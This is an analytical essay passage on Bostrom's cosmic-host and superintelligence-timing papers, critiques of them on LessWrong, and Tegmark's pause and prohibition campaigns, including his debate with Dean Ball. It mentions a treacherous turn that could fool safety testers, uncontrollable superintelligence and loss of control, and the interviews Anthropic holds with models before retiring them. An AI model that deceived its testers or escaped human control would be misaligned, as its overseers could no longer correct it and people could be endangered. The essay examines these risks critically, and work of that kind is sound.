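The company also interviews models before retiring them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes a case that resembles the pilot project. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The model's interview answers had included an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic concedes that such answers can depend on the context of the interview. A language model can also write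 that it wants something because people in its training text wrote the same. The newsletter is therefore poor evidence that the model has wishes, but it sets the kind of precedent Bostrom and Shulman asked for.

### The cosmic host

In his work with Shulman, Bostrom asks how people should treat the minds they create. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers minds that may be far more powerful than we are and may already exist. The paper is a draft in outline form, and Bostrom hedges most of its claims with "may" or "might". The "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of existence.

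Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host, because one could exist in several ways. If we live in a computer simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, though he admits the part we can observe may well contain none. Some theories in physics imply other universes. A god would also qualify, as would a superintelligence that humanity builds later.

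The host may not directly control everything, either because it is too far away to reach us or because it holds back on purpose. Bostrom compares a host that holds back to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to use a serum that would guarantee it. The parents still care what the child chooses, and the host may care what we choose. It might also influence us without any contact. For example, a distant civilisation might be able to predict our behaviour, and do something we value in its own region only if it predicts that we will act as it wishes. If we worked this out, we would have a reason to act that way.

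The host might consist of many beings with different aims, so Bostrom has to explain why they would share any norms. One possibility is that advanced societies come to hold similar values once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. He allows that nearly all AIs that depart from their makers' intentions might go wrong in the same direction. Claim 1, orthogonality, would then still be true of possible minds but would be a poor guide to the minds that civilisations actually build. The other possibility is that members of the host keep their different aims but cooperate anyway, just as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

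Bostrom thinks that if cosmic norms exist, we have prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that our prospects might depend on how the host responds to our conduct. One moral reason resembles courtesy. If everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. Another moral reason is modesty about our judgement. The host's members would know far more than we do about almost everything else, so it would be surprising if we were better judges of right and wrong.

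He also suggests that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. This idea builds on his draft *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), which treats morality, law and custom as broadly the same sort of thing. On this account, a society's moral norms are the rules its members would enforce if they first corrected their straightforward mistakes. He imagines one community that favours blue people and another that favours green people, and advises them to develop shared norms if they have to deal with each other a lot. The cosmic host extends this reasoning to the widest possible community. Anyone who thinks that a cruel rule stays wrong however many powerful beings enforce it will reject this step, but can still accept the argument from courtesy.

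### A different goal for superintelligence

Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates, respects the host's norms and does not insist on getting its way. It could still use some resources for its own purposes, but we would not decide how much its interests count. The cosmic order might give one vote to each civilisation, or one to each joule of available energy.

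This changes the goal Bostrom stated in 2014. *Superintelligence* was largely about how to give an AI human values before it became too powerful to correct, and he wanted the result to serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. An AI that protected human values wherever it could reach would have largely met that goal. He now writes that it may be wrong and unwise to insist that human norms prevail at all costs. He still wants to protect human interests, but he treats humanity as one party among many.

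People might lose little from the change. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. The 99.99 percent compromise is based on the same idea. In both cases, people give up nearly everything they could conceivably own but still have more than they could easily use.

Bostrom also thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. People know little about cosmic norms and have little power beyond Earth. A superintelligence could work out these norms and act on them across a much larger region. One that was fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, which limits how badly things could go from the host's point of view.

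He adds that the host might favour an early superintelligence. A delay of a few decades probably matters little to the host in itself, but it could increase the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and its competitors will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium. Bostrom thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce it may grow. He described the same risk to UnHerd as "permafrost", but here he considers the host's interests as well as ours.

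The argument for building superintelligence quickly is weak even if one accepts that the cosmic host exists. A quarrelsome superintelligence might be worse for the host than none, so the host would want us to wait if haste made a quarrelsome one more likely. Bostrom says it is very unclear whether a shorter timeline would give the AI a better or worse character. He also says the host may prefer us to solve alignment first, if this doesn't much increase the risk of never building superintelligence. He leaves the whole subject out of his later model of when to launch superintelligence.

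### Six assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique published on LessWrong in March 2026, finds that Bostrom's argument rests on six assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is that some version of rationality is a useful guide to how alien and artificial minds behave. The next three are that advanced civilisations exist elsewhere, that some of them can coordinate, and that these have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. The last two are that some of those preferences bind us morally or are prudent to follow, and that a superintelligence can discover them. If each assumption were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only about 26 percent.

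The critic doubts several of them. Octopuses thrive without building radio telescopes, so an alien mind might be well adapted to its world and have nothing like our technology or moral concepts. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. Messages between them could take thousands of years, making agreements hard to negotiate or enforce. A rule that holds only because the strong can impose it is domination, not a norm, and would give us prudential reasons to comply but hardly any moral ones. Even a superintelligence may be unable to establish by pure thought whether a host exists, in which case it would need evidence such as alien signals.

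We also do not know what the norms require, so the critic calls Bostrom's humility sensible but of little practical use. The critic suggests that very different civilisations might share some norms, such as keeping accurate beliefs, prioritising the prevention of extreme suffering, and avoiding irreversible decisions. Many people would recommend these without thinking about aliens, so the idea of a cosmic host seems to add little.

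Bostrom could reply that even a small chance of a host matters if we would give up little by respecting it. He argues that a cooperative AI with modest demands would suit a very wide range of hosts, and people would want an AI like that anyway. But this reply doesn't justify advice that could leave us much worse off, such as avoiding a long pause. To justify that advice, we would need to know what the host wants, and an unknown host might want the opposite.

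The critic also tested how current language models respond to the idea. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* describes the set-up, in which six simulated delegates draft a "constitution", a set of principles for an AI to follow. Five delegates represent ethical traditions such as Kantian or virtue ethics, and the sixth represents the cosmic host, with a voting weight that varies from 0 to 90 percent. The critic then gave the constitutions to several models and asked them to choose what to do in 30 moral scenarios, which pit cosmic-host reasoning against more conventional answers.

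*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports the results. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that your cooperation is evidence that beings elsewhere who reason as you do will cooperate too. Of the leading closed models, only Google's Gemini moved readily towards the cosmic host's side. Anthropic's models kept favouring the people close at hand, and OpenAI's whatever reduced suffering. Gemini still moved when the critic removed every mention of aliens and simulations and left only the decision theory, so it seems to have responded more to the form of the reasoning than to the host.

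The critic ran most of the tests only three times, and choosing an answer to a short story is very different from discovering cosmic norms. The results still bear on Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence would be more willing than people to follow such norms. Models of roughly similar ability responded differently to the same constitutions, which suggests that a model's willingness depends more on how its developer trained it than on how intelligent it is.

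## Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. The patient may die on the operating table. Without the operation, the risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Without superintelligence, people also keep dying, at a rate of about 170,000 a day. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since someone who refuses to play roulette walks away unharmed. He cites Russell among those who have used that comparison to warn about superintelligence.

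Humanity may do well to delay launching superintelligence, but not for too long, like a patient waiting for a better surgeon. Bostrom uses a series of mathematical models to work out how long the delay should be. In all of them he takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist and gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. He also leaves out everything he calls "arcane", including simulations, aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

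### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. He supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, so the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies immediately.

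Let *x* be the probability that everyone dies. Launching gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more expected years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk, the average person could still expect 140 more years.

The threshold is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If people could expect 60 years instead of 40, it would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. For the general case, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is before and after. Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

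*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

With only 20 extra years but a life twice as good, the threshold rises from 33 to 67 percent.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that its model would rate killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the other 3 percent 1,400 years each as highly as launching superintelligence at a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. He said the model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and ignores how people feel about gambles and unequal outcomes. He also thought that actively killing people might differ morally from letting a risky technology proceed. His reply is fair, but it means that the 97 percent figure is of very little use in deciding what to do.

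### How long to wait

Safety researchers can use extra time to make a launch less likely to fail, but people go on dying while they work. In his next model, Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−λ*t*), where λ = −ln(1 − *g*). If the launch happens at time *t*, a person's expected remaining years are

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−λ*t*)) / *m*₁

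The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(*t*) is at its highest when its derivative is zero, which happens when the remaining risk is

*p*₀e^(−λ*t*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + λ)

Waiting should stop once the risk falls to that level. Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same result, solved for the launch date and with *r* in place of λ. If the risk starts below that level, the best time to launch is now.

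Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Then *m*₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007, and λ is about 0.105. The stopping point is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6 percent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, the same wait as in Bostrom's table. About 21 percent of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Someone alive today would have a 64 percent chance of living until the launch and surviving it, compared with 50 percent if the launch happened now. They could expect to live about 910 more years instead of 700.

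The first year of waiting is worthwhile because it raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 55 percent, while the chance of dying before the launch is 2.5 percent. Each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so each further year improves the odds less, while the death rate stays the same. When the remaining risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, the benefit and harm of waiting another year are equal.

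The next table assumes a starting risk of 50 percent and varies the rate of progress. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the stopping points come from the formula above. The last column shows what happens if people also discount the future, meaning they care less about benefits that are further away.

| Yearly fall in risk | Stopping point, no discounting | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
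|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, an early launch is best when progress is either very fast or very slow. If it is very fast, researchers soon remove nearly all the risk, and people launch at a risk of about 1 percent because they would gain little by waiting longer. If it is very slow, people launch at a risk of 50 percent, because a year of waiting hardly improves the odds and 2.5 percent of the population dies in that time.

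Discounting weakens the case for hurrying, since most of the 1,400 years are centuries away. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the threshold in the launch-now-or-never model falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the timing formula, adding the discount rate ρ to the denominator changes the stopping point to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + ρ + λ). Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but 3 percent, which he calls a medium rate, turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait when progress is slow.

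The waits shorten further if he assumes that a successful launch also makes life better. If life becomes twice as good, the wait in the 10 percent case drops from 11.3 years to 6.7, and the 29-year wait disappears. A large enough improvement can reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon. Beyond some point, further improvement changes little, because what matters is the chance of living to enjoy it. With 3 percent discounting and 10 percent progress, no improvement in life would justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34 percent.

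Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom allows for this kind of caution by giving each additional year of life less value than the one before. This lengthens the wait before launch from 6.7 years to 8.4, and people still launch at a risk of about 21 percent.

### Reaching port quickly, docking slowly

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and a pause between having it and deploying it widely. He deliberately leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined in this paper. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it, see how it fails and use it to help with the work. Progress would then slow as the easiest problems run out. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives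 and 25 percent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an example in which AGI is five years away, safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk. In that example, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 15 percent. If the risk today were 20 percent instead, the best pause would be 3.6 months.

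Bostrom built these lengths into the model. He assumes that the fastest progress lasts 3.6 months and that the two fast periods together last 1.3 years, so in both cases the best pause ends exactly when a fast period does. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends on his guess that the gains come early and then dwindle. Claim 3, the treacherous turn, is a reason to doubt this guess, because the first months of testing might make researchers more confident without making the launch much safer.

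The model also gives a reason to build AGI sooner. In the 20 percent case, if people could bring AGI forward, they would do best to skip the five years of preparation, build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch after 1.3 years instead of 5.3, at a risk of about 10 percent instead of 8. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk today were 80 percent, the best plan would be to take the full five years and then pause for three more.

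He then adds safety tests. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk of killing everyone, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Such tests catch terrible systems much more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. People can launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, so they no longer need to fix a launch date in advance. Even with tests, the best policy in Bostrom's eight scenarios has people launching at an average risk of between 4 and 21 percent. The policy also works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

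Better medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios where AGI already exists and the risk is 80 percent, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18 if the death rate drops immediately to the level he expects after a successful launch. It shrinks to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles instead, perhaps because AI has made weapons easier to build. A commenter on LessWrong complained that Bostrom treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. That likelihood matters a great deal because his case for hurrying assumes that most people now alive will otherwise die within a few decades. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

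### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom does not present these results as policy advice. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could backfire. If governments impose a pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would be useful. If a pause exempts national security, the work may move into the military, where there would be less openness and more interest in destructive uses. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends, leaving society no time to get used to weaker systems first.

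He describes another way a temporary pause could become the permanent ban he fears. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to put it off once more, just as a swimmer at the edge of cold water can keep deciding to go in a minute later.

One critic replied that many of these describe failed pauses. An effective treaty would also stop research on chips and algorithms, so nothing would build up while it was in force. This deals with the danger of a sudden leap, but such a treaty would need even stricter enforcement. Bostrom also worries that the authorities needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

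Bostrom most favours the voluntary pause from his paper on the cosmic host, in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, and in his models the best pause is often longer than a year. A moratorium could last longer, and Ord, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, has supported one. Bostrom sees more danger in a moratorium that grows out of a general public movement against AI than in one that officials adopt for practical reasons. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, he suggests, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

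### Who counts

People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner. He rejects one argument for waiting, that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, because the things that make old age hard might disappear. Even now, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

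On LessWrong, the main dispute was over whose interests and wishes Bostrom had left out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. A person-affecting view could count all these wishes, because the people who have them already exist, but Bostrom's models include only the length and quality of people's own lives. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He conceded that he had set aside people's wish for humanity to survive.

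Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that Bostrom's ethical premise settles the answer in advance. If only the present generation matters, and only AI can let it live for centuries, then gambling a great deal on AI will obviously be worth it. He thought that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. That goes a little too far, since in Bostrom's simplest model an all-or-nothing gamble is worth taking only if it has at least a 3 percent chance of success. Habryka's other example is harder to answer. Bostrom's models would count no loss if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, an outcome that Habryka said practically any politician would call a catastrophe.

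Bostrom answered that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated ethical view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. He also said that many of his earlier papers took the impersonal view, which counts possible future people too and is even further from how governments behave. Another commenter agreed that most people put their living relatives well ahead of distant descendants. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

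Bostrom presents the surgery analogy in his abstract and conclusion as simply the right one, but it is right only if future people do not count. His subtitle does say that the paper is about existing people, and it is normal in philosophy to work out what a single ethical view implies. Steven Levy's objection about extinction applies to the analogy too, since a failed operation kills only the patient.

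Even a small concession to future generations can justify a much later launch. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model to see how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months and expect 1,120 more years of life. People who made the sacrifice could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The longer wait would lower the chance of extinction from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. In every case the commenter tried, the sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years.

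The 2026 model differs sharply from Bostrom's earlier work. Claim 5, which puts reducing existential risk first, comes from the closing sentence of *Superintelligence*. In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", he argued that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 model, people who face a 50 percent risk wait less than ten years and then launch with a risk of nearly 19 percent remaining. Nearly all of this difference comes from whether future people count, and Bostrom has not said that his earlier conclusion was wrong, so the paper does not overturn claim 5. He had planned to analyse the launch date from the impersonal view as well, but in his introduction on LessWrong he said that this "might never get done". Until he does, his only detailed calculation of when to launch leaves out the consideration he put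 first in *Superintelligence*.

### Who would own it

These models leave open who should decide on the launch and who should profit from it. Bostrom addressed part of that question in a 2025 working paper, "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI". He proposes that private companies develop AGI under rules set by governments, and that people and institutions worldwide be able to buy shares in them. He compares this with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. One advantage is speed, since companies, shareholders and the laws that protect them already exist, while a new international body could take years to set up. Another is the weaker pressure to race that he described to Gulan. But people who cannot afford shares would get little from them, and small foreign investors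 would have almost no say over when a company launched. The government of the country where the company is based could also seize it just when its shares became most valuable.

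## Tegmark's move from mapping scenarios to campaigning for a ban

Since ChatGPT appeared, Max Tegmark has campaigned first for a six-month pause in AI development and then for an indefinite ban on building superintelligence. Most of the twelve futures he described in *Life 3.0* contain a superintelligence, but he now wants governments to stop anyone from building one until scientists agree that it can be controlled and the public agrees that it is wanted. Bostrom, by contrast, fears that even a temporary halt to AI development could become permanent.

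### The pause letter and the Senate

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. FLI also argued that unelected technology executives should not decide whether to run the risks of building such systems.

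Russell was among the first to sign, along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Elon Musk. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, put the number of signatures at more than 30,000. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it did not commit them to stop anything.

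Tegmark submitted his written statement to the Senate forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts, on 24 October 2023. The six months had run out by then, and he asked for permanent rules instead of another pause. Developers of highly capable general-purpose AI would need an independent audit and a licence before deploying it. They would have to prove that it was suitable, rather than leaving regulators to prove that it was dangerous. He also wanted a federal AI authority, a register of large training runs, legal liability for developers and more money for safety research.

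Tegmark divided AI into three categories. Narrow systems do one job. Controllable general-purpose systems do many jobs, about as well as the brightest people and sometimes better. Uncontrollable systems, which he equated with superintelligence, far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks. He asked Congress not to license the development of uncontrollable systems until it could be certain of keeping them under control.

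Tegmark wrote that superintelligence "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled by humans". That does not follow from his definition, which concerns what a system can do rather than whether people can control it. Russell proposed a way to control such systems in *Human Compatible*. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, Tegmark does not need to argue that it is dangerous, but he must show that the systems companies are likely to build would fit the definition.

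Tegmark argued that AI development should stop short of superintelligence because people do not need it. He claimed that the AI of 2023, with further refinement, could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, and decades of accelerating growth. He attributed this to unnamed experts and gave no estimate to support it. If it is true, a prohibition would forgo very few benefits. But if some cures require much more capable systems, people will die waiting for them, a loss that Bostrom's launch models include.

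Tegmark also drew a lesson from nuclear power, which The Daily Beast gave as an example of a technology that fear held back. He blamed the fear on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over thirty years. Engineers at the firm that made the faulty mechanism had noticed the flaw beforehand but failed to tell its customers. Tegmark argued that stricter oversight would probably have prevented the accident and saved the industry, and that AI companies should want regulation for the same reason.

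The following May, Senate leaders published a plan for AI legislation. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) praised it as a step towards restraining an arms race driven by corporate profits.

### A prohibition with two conditions

FLI published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

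In one respect Tegmark was now asking for less than in 2023. The pause letter would have stopped work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, while the new statement did not restrict the far more powerful systems that companies were selling by 2025. But the pause would have lasted only a few months, and the prohibition might be permanent. The first condition also implies that people could one day control a superintelligence, so he had moved away from the definition he gave the Senate.

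FLI wanted to show that opposition to superintelligence crossed political lines. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later web copy of the institute's press release, lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, a papal adviser, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Barack Obama's national security adviser. The right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Fortune (2025) described their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

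Russell signed this statement as well. Bloomberg reported it under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition but not the second, under which the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe.

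It is unclear whether Bostrom or Ord signed either document. FLI's release names neither of them, but it mentions only a few dozen of the signatories. Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban would have been an obvious reason not to sign the second document.

FLI released a poll of American adults with the statement. It asked about three things, which the press release summarises without giving the exact wording of the questions:

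- 5 percent supported the current state of affairs, which FLI described as unregulated development.
- 73 percent wanted robust regulation of advanced AI.
- 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

In another report that day, Fortune (2025) worded the condition in the last result as "provably safe", a much stricter test than scientific agreement. Few engineers can prove that a complicated machine is safe, so the wording could have affected the answers.

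Tegmark told the press that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". None of the three results shows this. He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which counts everyone who was undecided or only wanted more rules as an opponent of a race. The relevant figure is 64 percent, which is a clear majority, but more than a third of the public did not endorse the main demand.

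### Two camps

That same month, Tegmark divided people who work on AI safety into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so they would prefer their own company or country to build it first. People in Camp B do not want anyone to race, because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, or to bring permanent tyranny or human extinction.

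Tegmark pointed out that both camps had signed the extinction statement of May 2023. The 2025 statement separated them, because people building superintelligence can worry about extinction but cannot consistently support a prohibition. Tegmark said he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. An employee at one of the companies told him he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark therefore invited others in that position to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did too.

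Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards like those for medicines. This division explains how two people who both call AI an extinction risk can want opposite policies. But Bostrom does not fit well in either camp, because he wants superintelligence and also favours a deliberate slowdown just before it arrives. The same would be true of someone who supports strict licensing because they hope a company will eventually qualify.

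### What a law would forbid

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the main objections to Tegmark directly in a debate in late 2025. The full exchange is in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball began with the difficulty of defining superintelligence. He asked Tegmark to imagine a future system, perhaps called GPT-7, that has solved the great open problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences and writes better code than any human. Ball expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but a law against superintelligence might easily forbid it.

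FLI's own wording illustrates this difficulty. In its press release, FLI defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The podcast's host, who signed the statement, described it as AI that significantly outperforms them at *essentially all* such tasks. Ball's GPT-7 might well meet the first definition but not the second.

Tegmark answered that the vagueness was deliberate. He said voters first agree that the law should forbid something, and experts then work out the details, as they did with laws against child pornography. He also said that a law need not mention superintelligence. It could list harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that the risk of each is acceptably small. A translation program would need almost no checks. For the most powerful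 systems, companies would have to calculate the risk, much as he said a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it builds a nuclear reactor.

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that damage babies' limbs would not stop one that damages their kidneys, so regulators instead require trials that look for any side effect. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States. The American number was low because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

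Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that a plane's turbine blades and thousands of other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Engineers worked out those standards from long experience, and no such standards exist for a general-purpose AI. Ball also objected to Tegmark's complaint that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence, saying that inspectors check a restaurant's kitchen but don't regulate the computers it used to order the ham.

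Ball and Tegmark were closer on policy than the title of their debate suggests. Ball admitted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst cases. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the developer and still recover very little. He had opposed one California safety bill in 2024 but supported a narrower one a year later, after OpenAI's o1 convinced him that models trained to reason would soon make biological and cyber attacks easier. But he wanted standards to develop gradually over a decade or more, while Tegmark thought superintelligence might arrive before those standards were ready. Tegmark said that people could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, but that nobody proposes learning that way with hydrogen bombs.

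At the end Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. That was true, but the licensing scheme Tegmark defended would have much the same effect, prohibiting superintelligence until a company could make a convincing safety case for it. He said that no company could do so yet, and that waiting twenty years for one would be fine. The comparison with medicines covers only the first of FLI's two conditions, however, since the FDA does not require strong public support for a drug before approving it.

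### Who would keep working behind the ban

Ball's second objection was that researchers would have to build and test at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If the law forbids everyone else to do this, he argued, some specially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, will do it and have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. His worst fear was a society in which a few people control AI, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their own lives. He thought a licensing system would make this more likely.

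Tegmark never directly answered Ball's point about monopoly, but he said many signatories feared the same concentration of power if the companies were left alone, with workers depending on handouts from the government or a few people in San Francisco. Both dangers are real, but the statement doesn't protect against the one Ball raised. To do so, FLI would need to say who may do the research that leads to a scientific consensus, and who would supervise them.

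Ball also worried about what a regulator would do with its powers. Tegmark acknowledged that people had signed for many reasons. Military figures saw a loss of control as a threat to national security, populists objected to making workers obsolete, and religious leaders thought that building something like a god insulted human dignity. Ball said that if a panel including union representatives had to approve GPT-7, the panel might reject a safe and useful system to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that the process could become very political and said he would be happy to start by requiring only that a company show its system will not overthrow the government.

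Bostrom's worry that a ban could become permanent is harder for Tegmark to answer. A scientific consensus could take decades, and a frightened public might withhold its support long after scientists were satisfied. Tegmark said that building superintelligence safely in twenty years would be much better than sprinting to build it in three. At the death rate Bostrom cites, about 1.2 billion people would die in those twenty years. Tegmark would have to answer that controllable tools would save many of them. He expects such tools to cure diseases, and he cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year. He and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence.

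### China

Ball said America would lose a great deal by slowing down while others did not. Tegmark answered that people confuse two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with powerful tools it controls. The other, which he called a "suicide race", is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He thought China's leaders would never let a company build something that could overthrow them.

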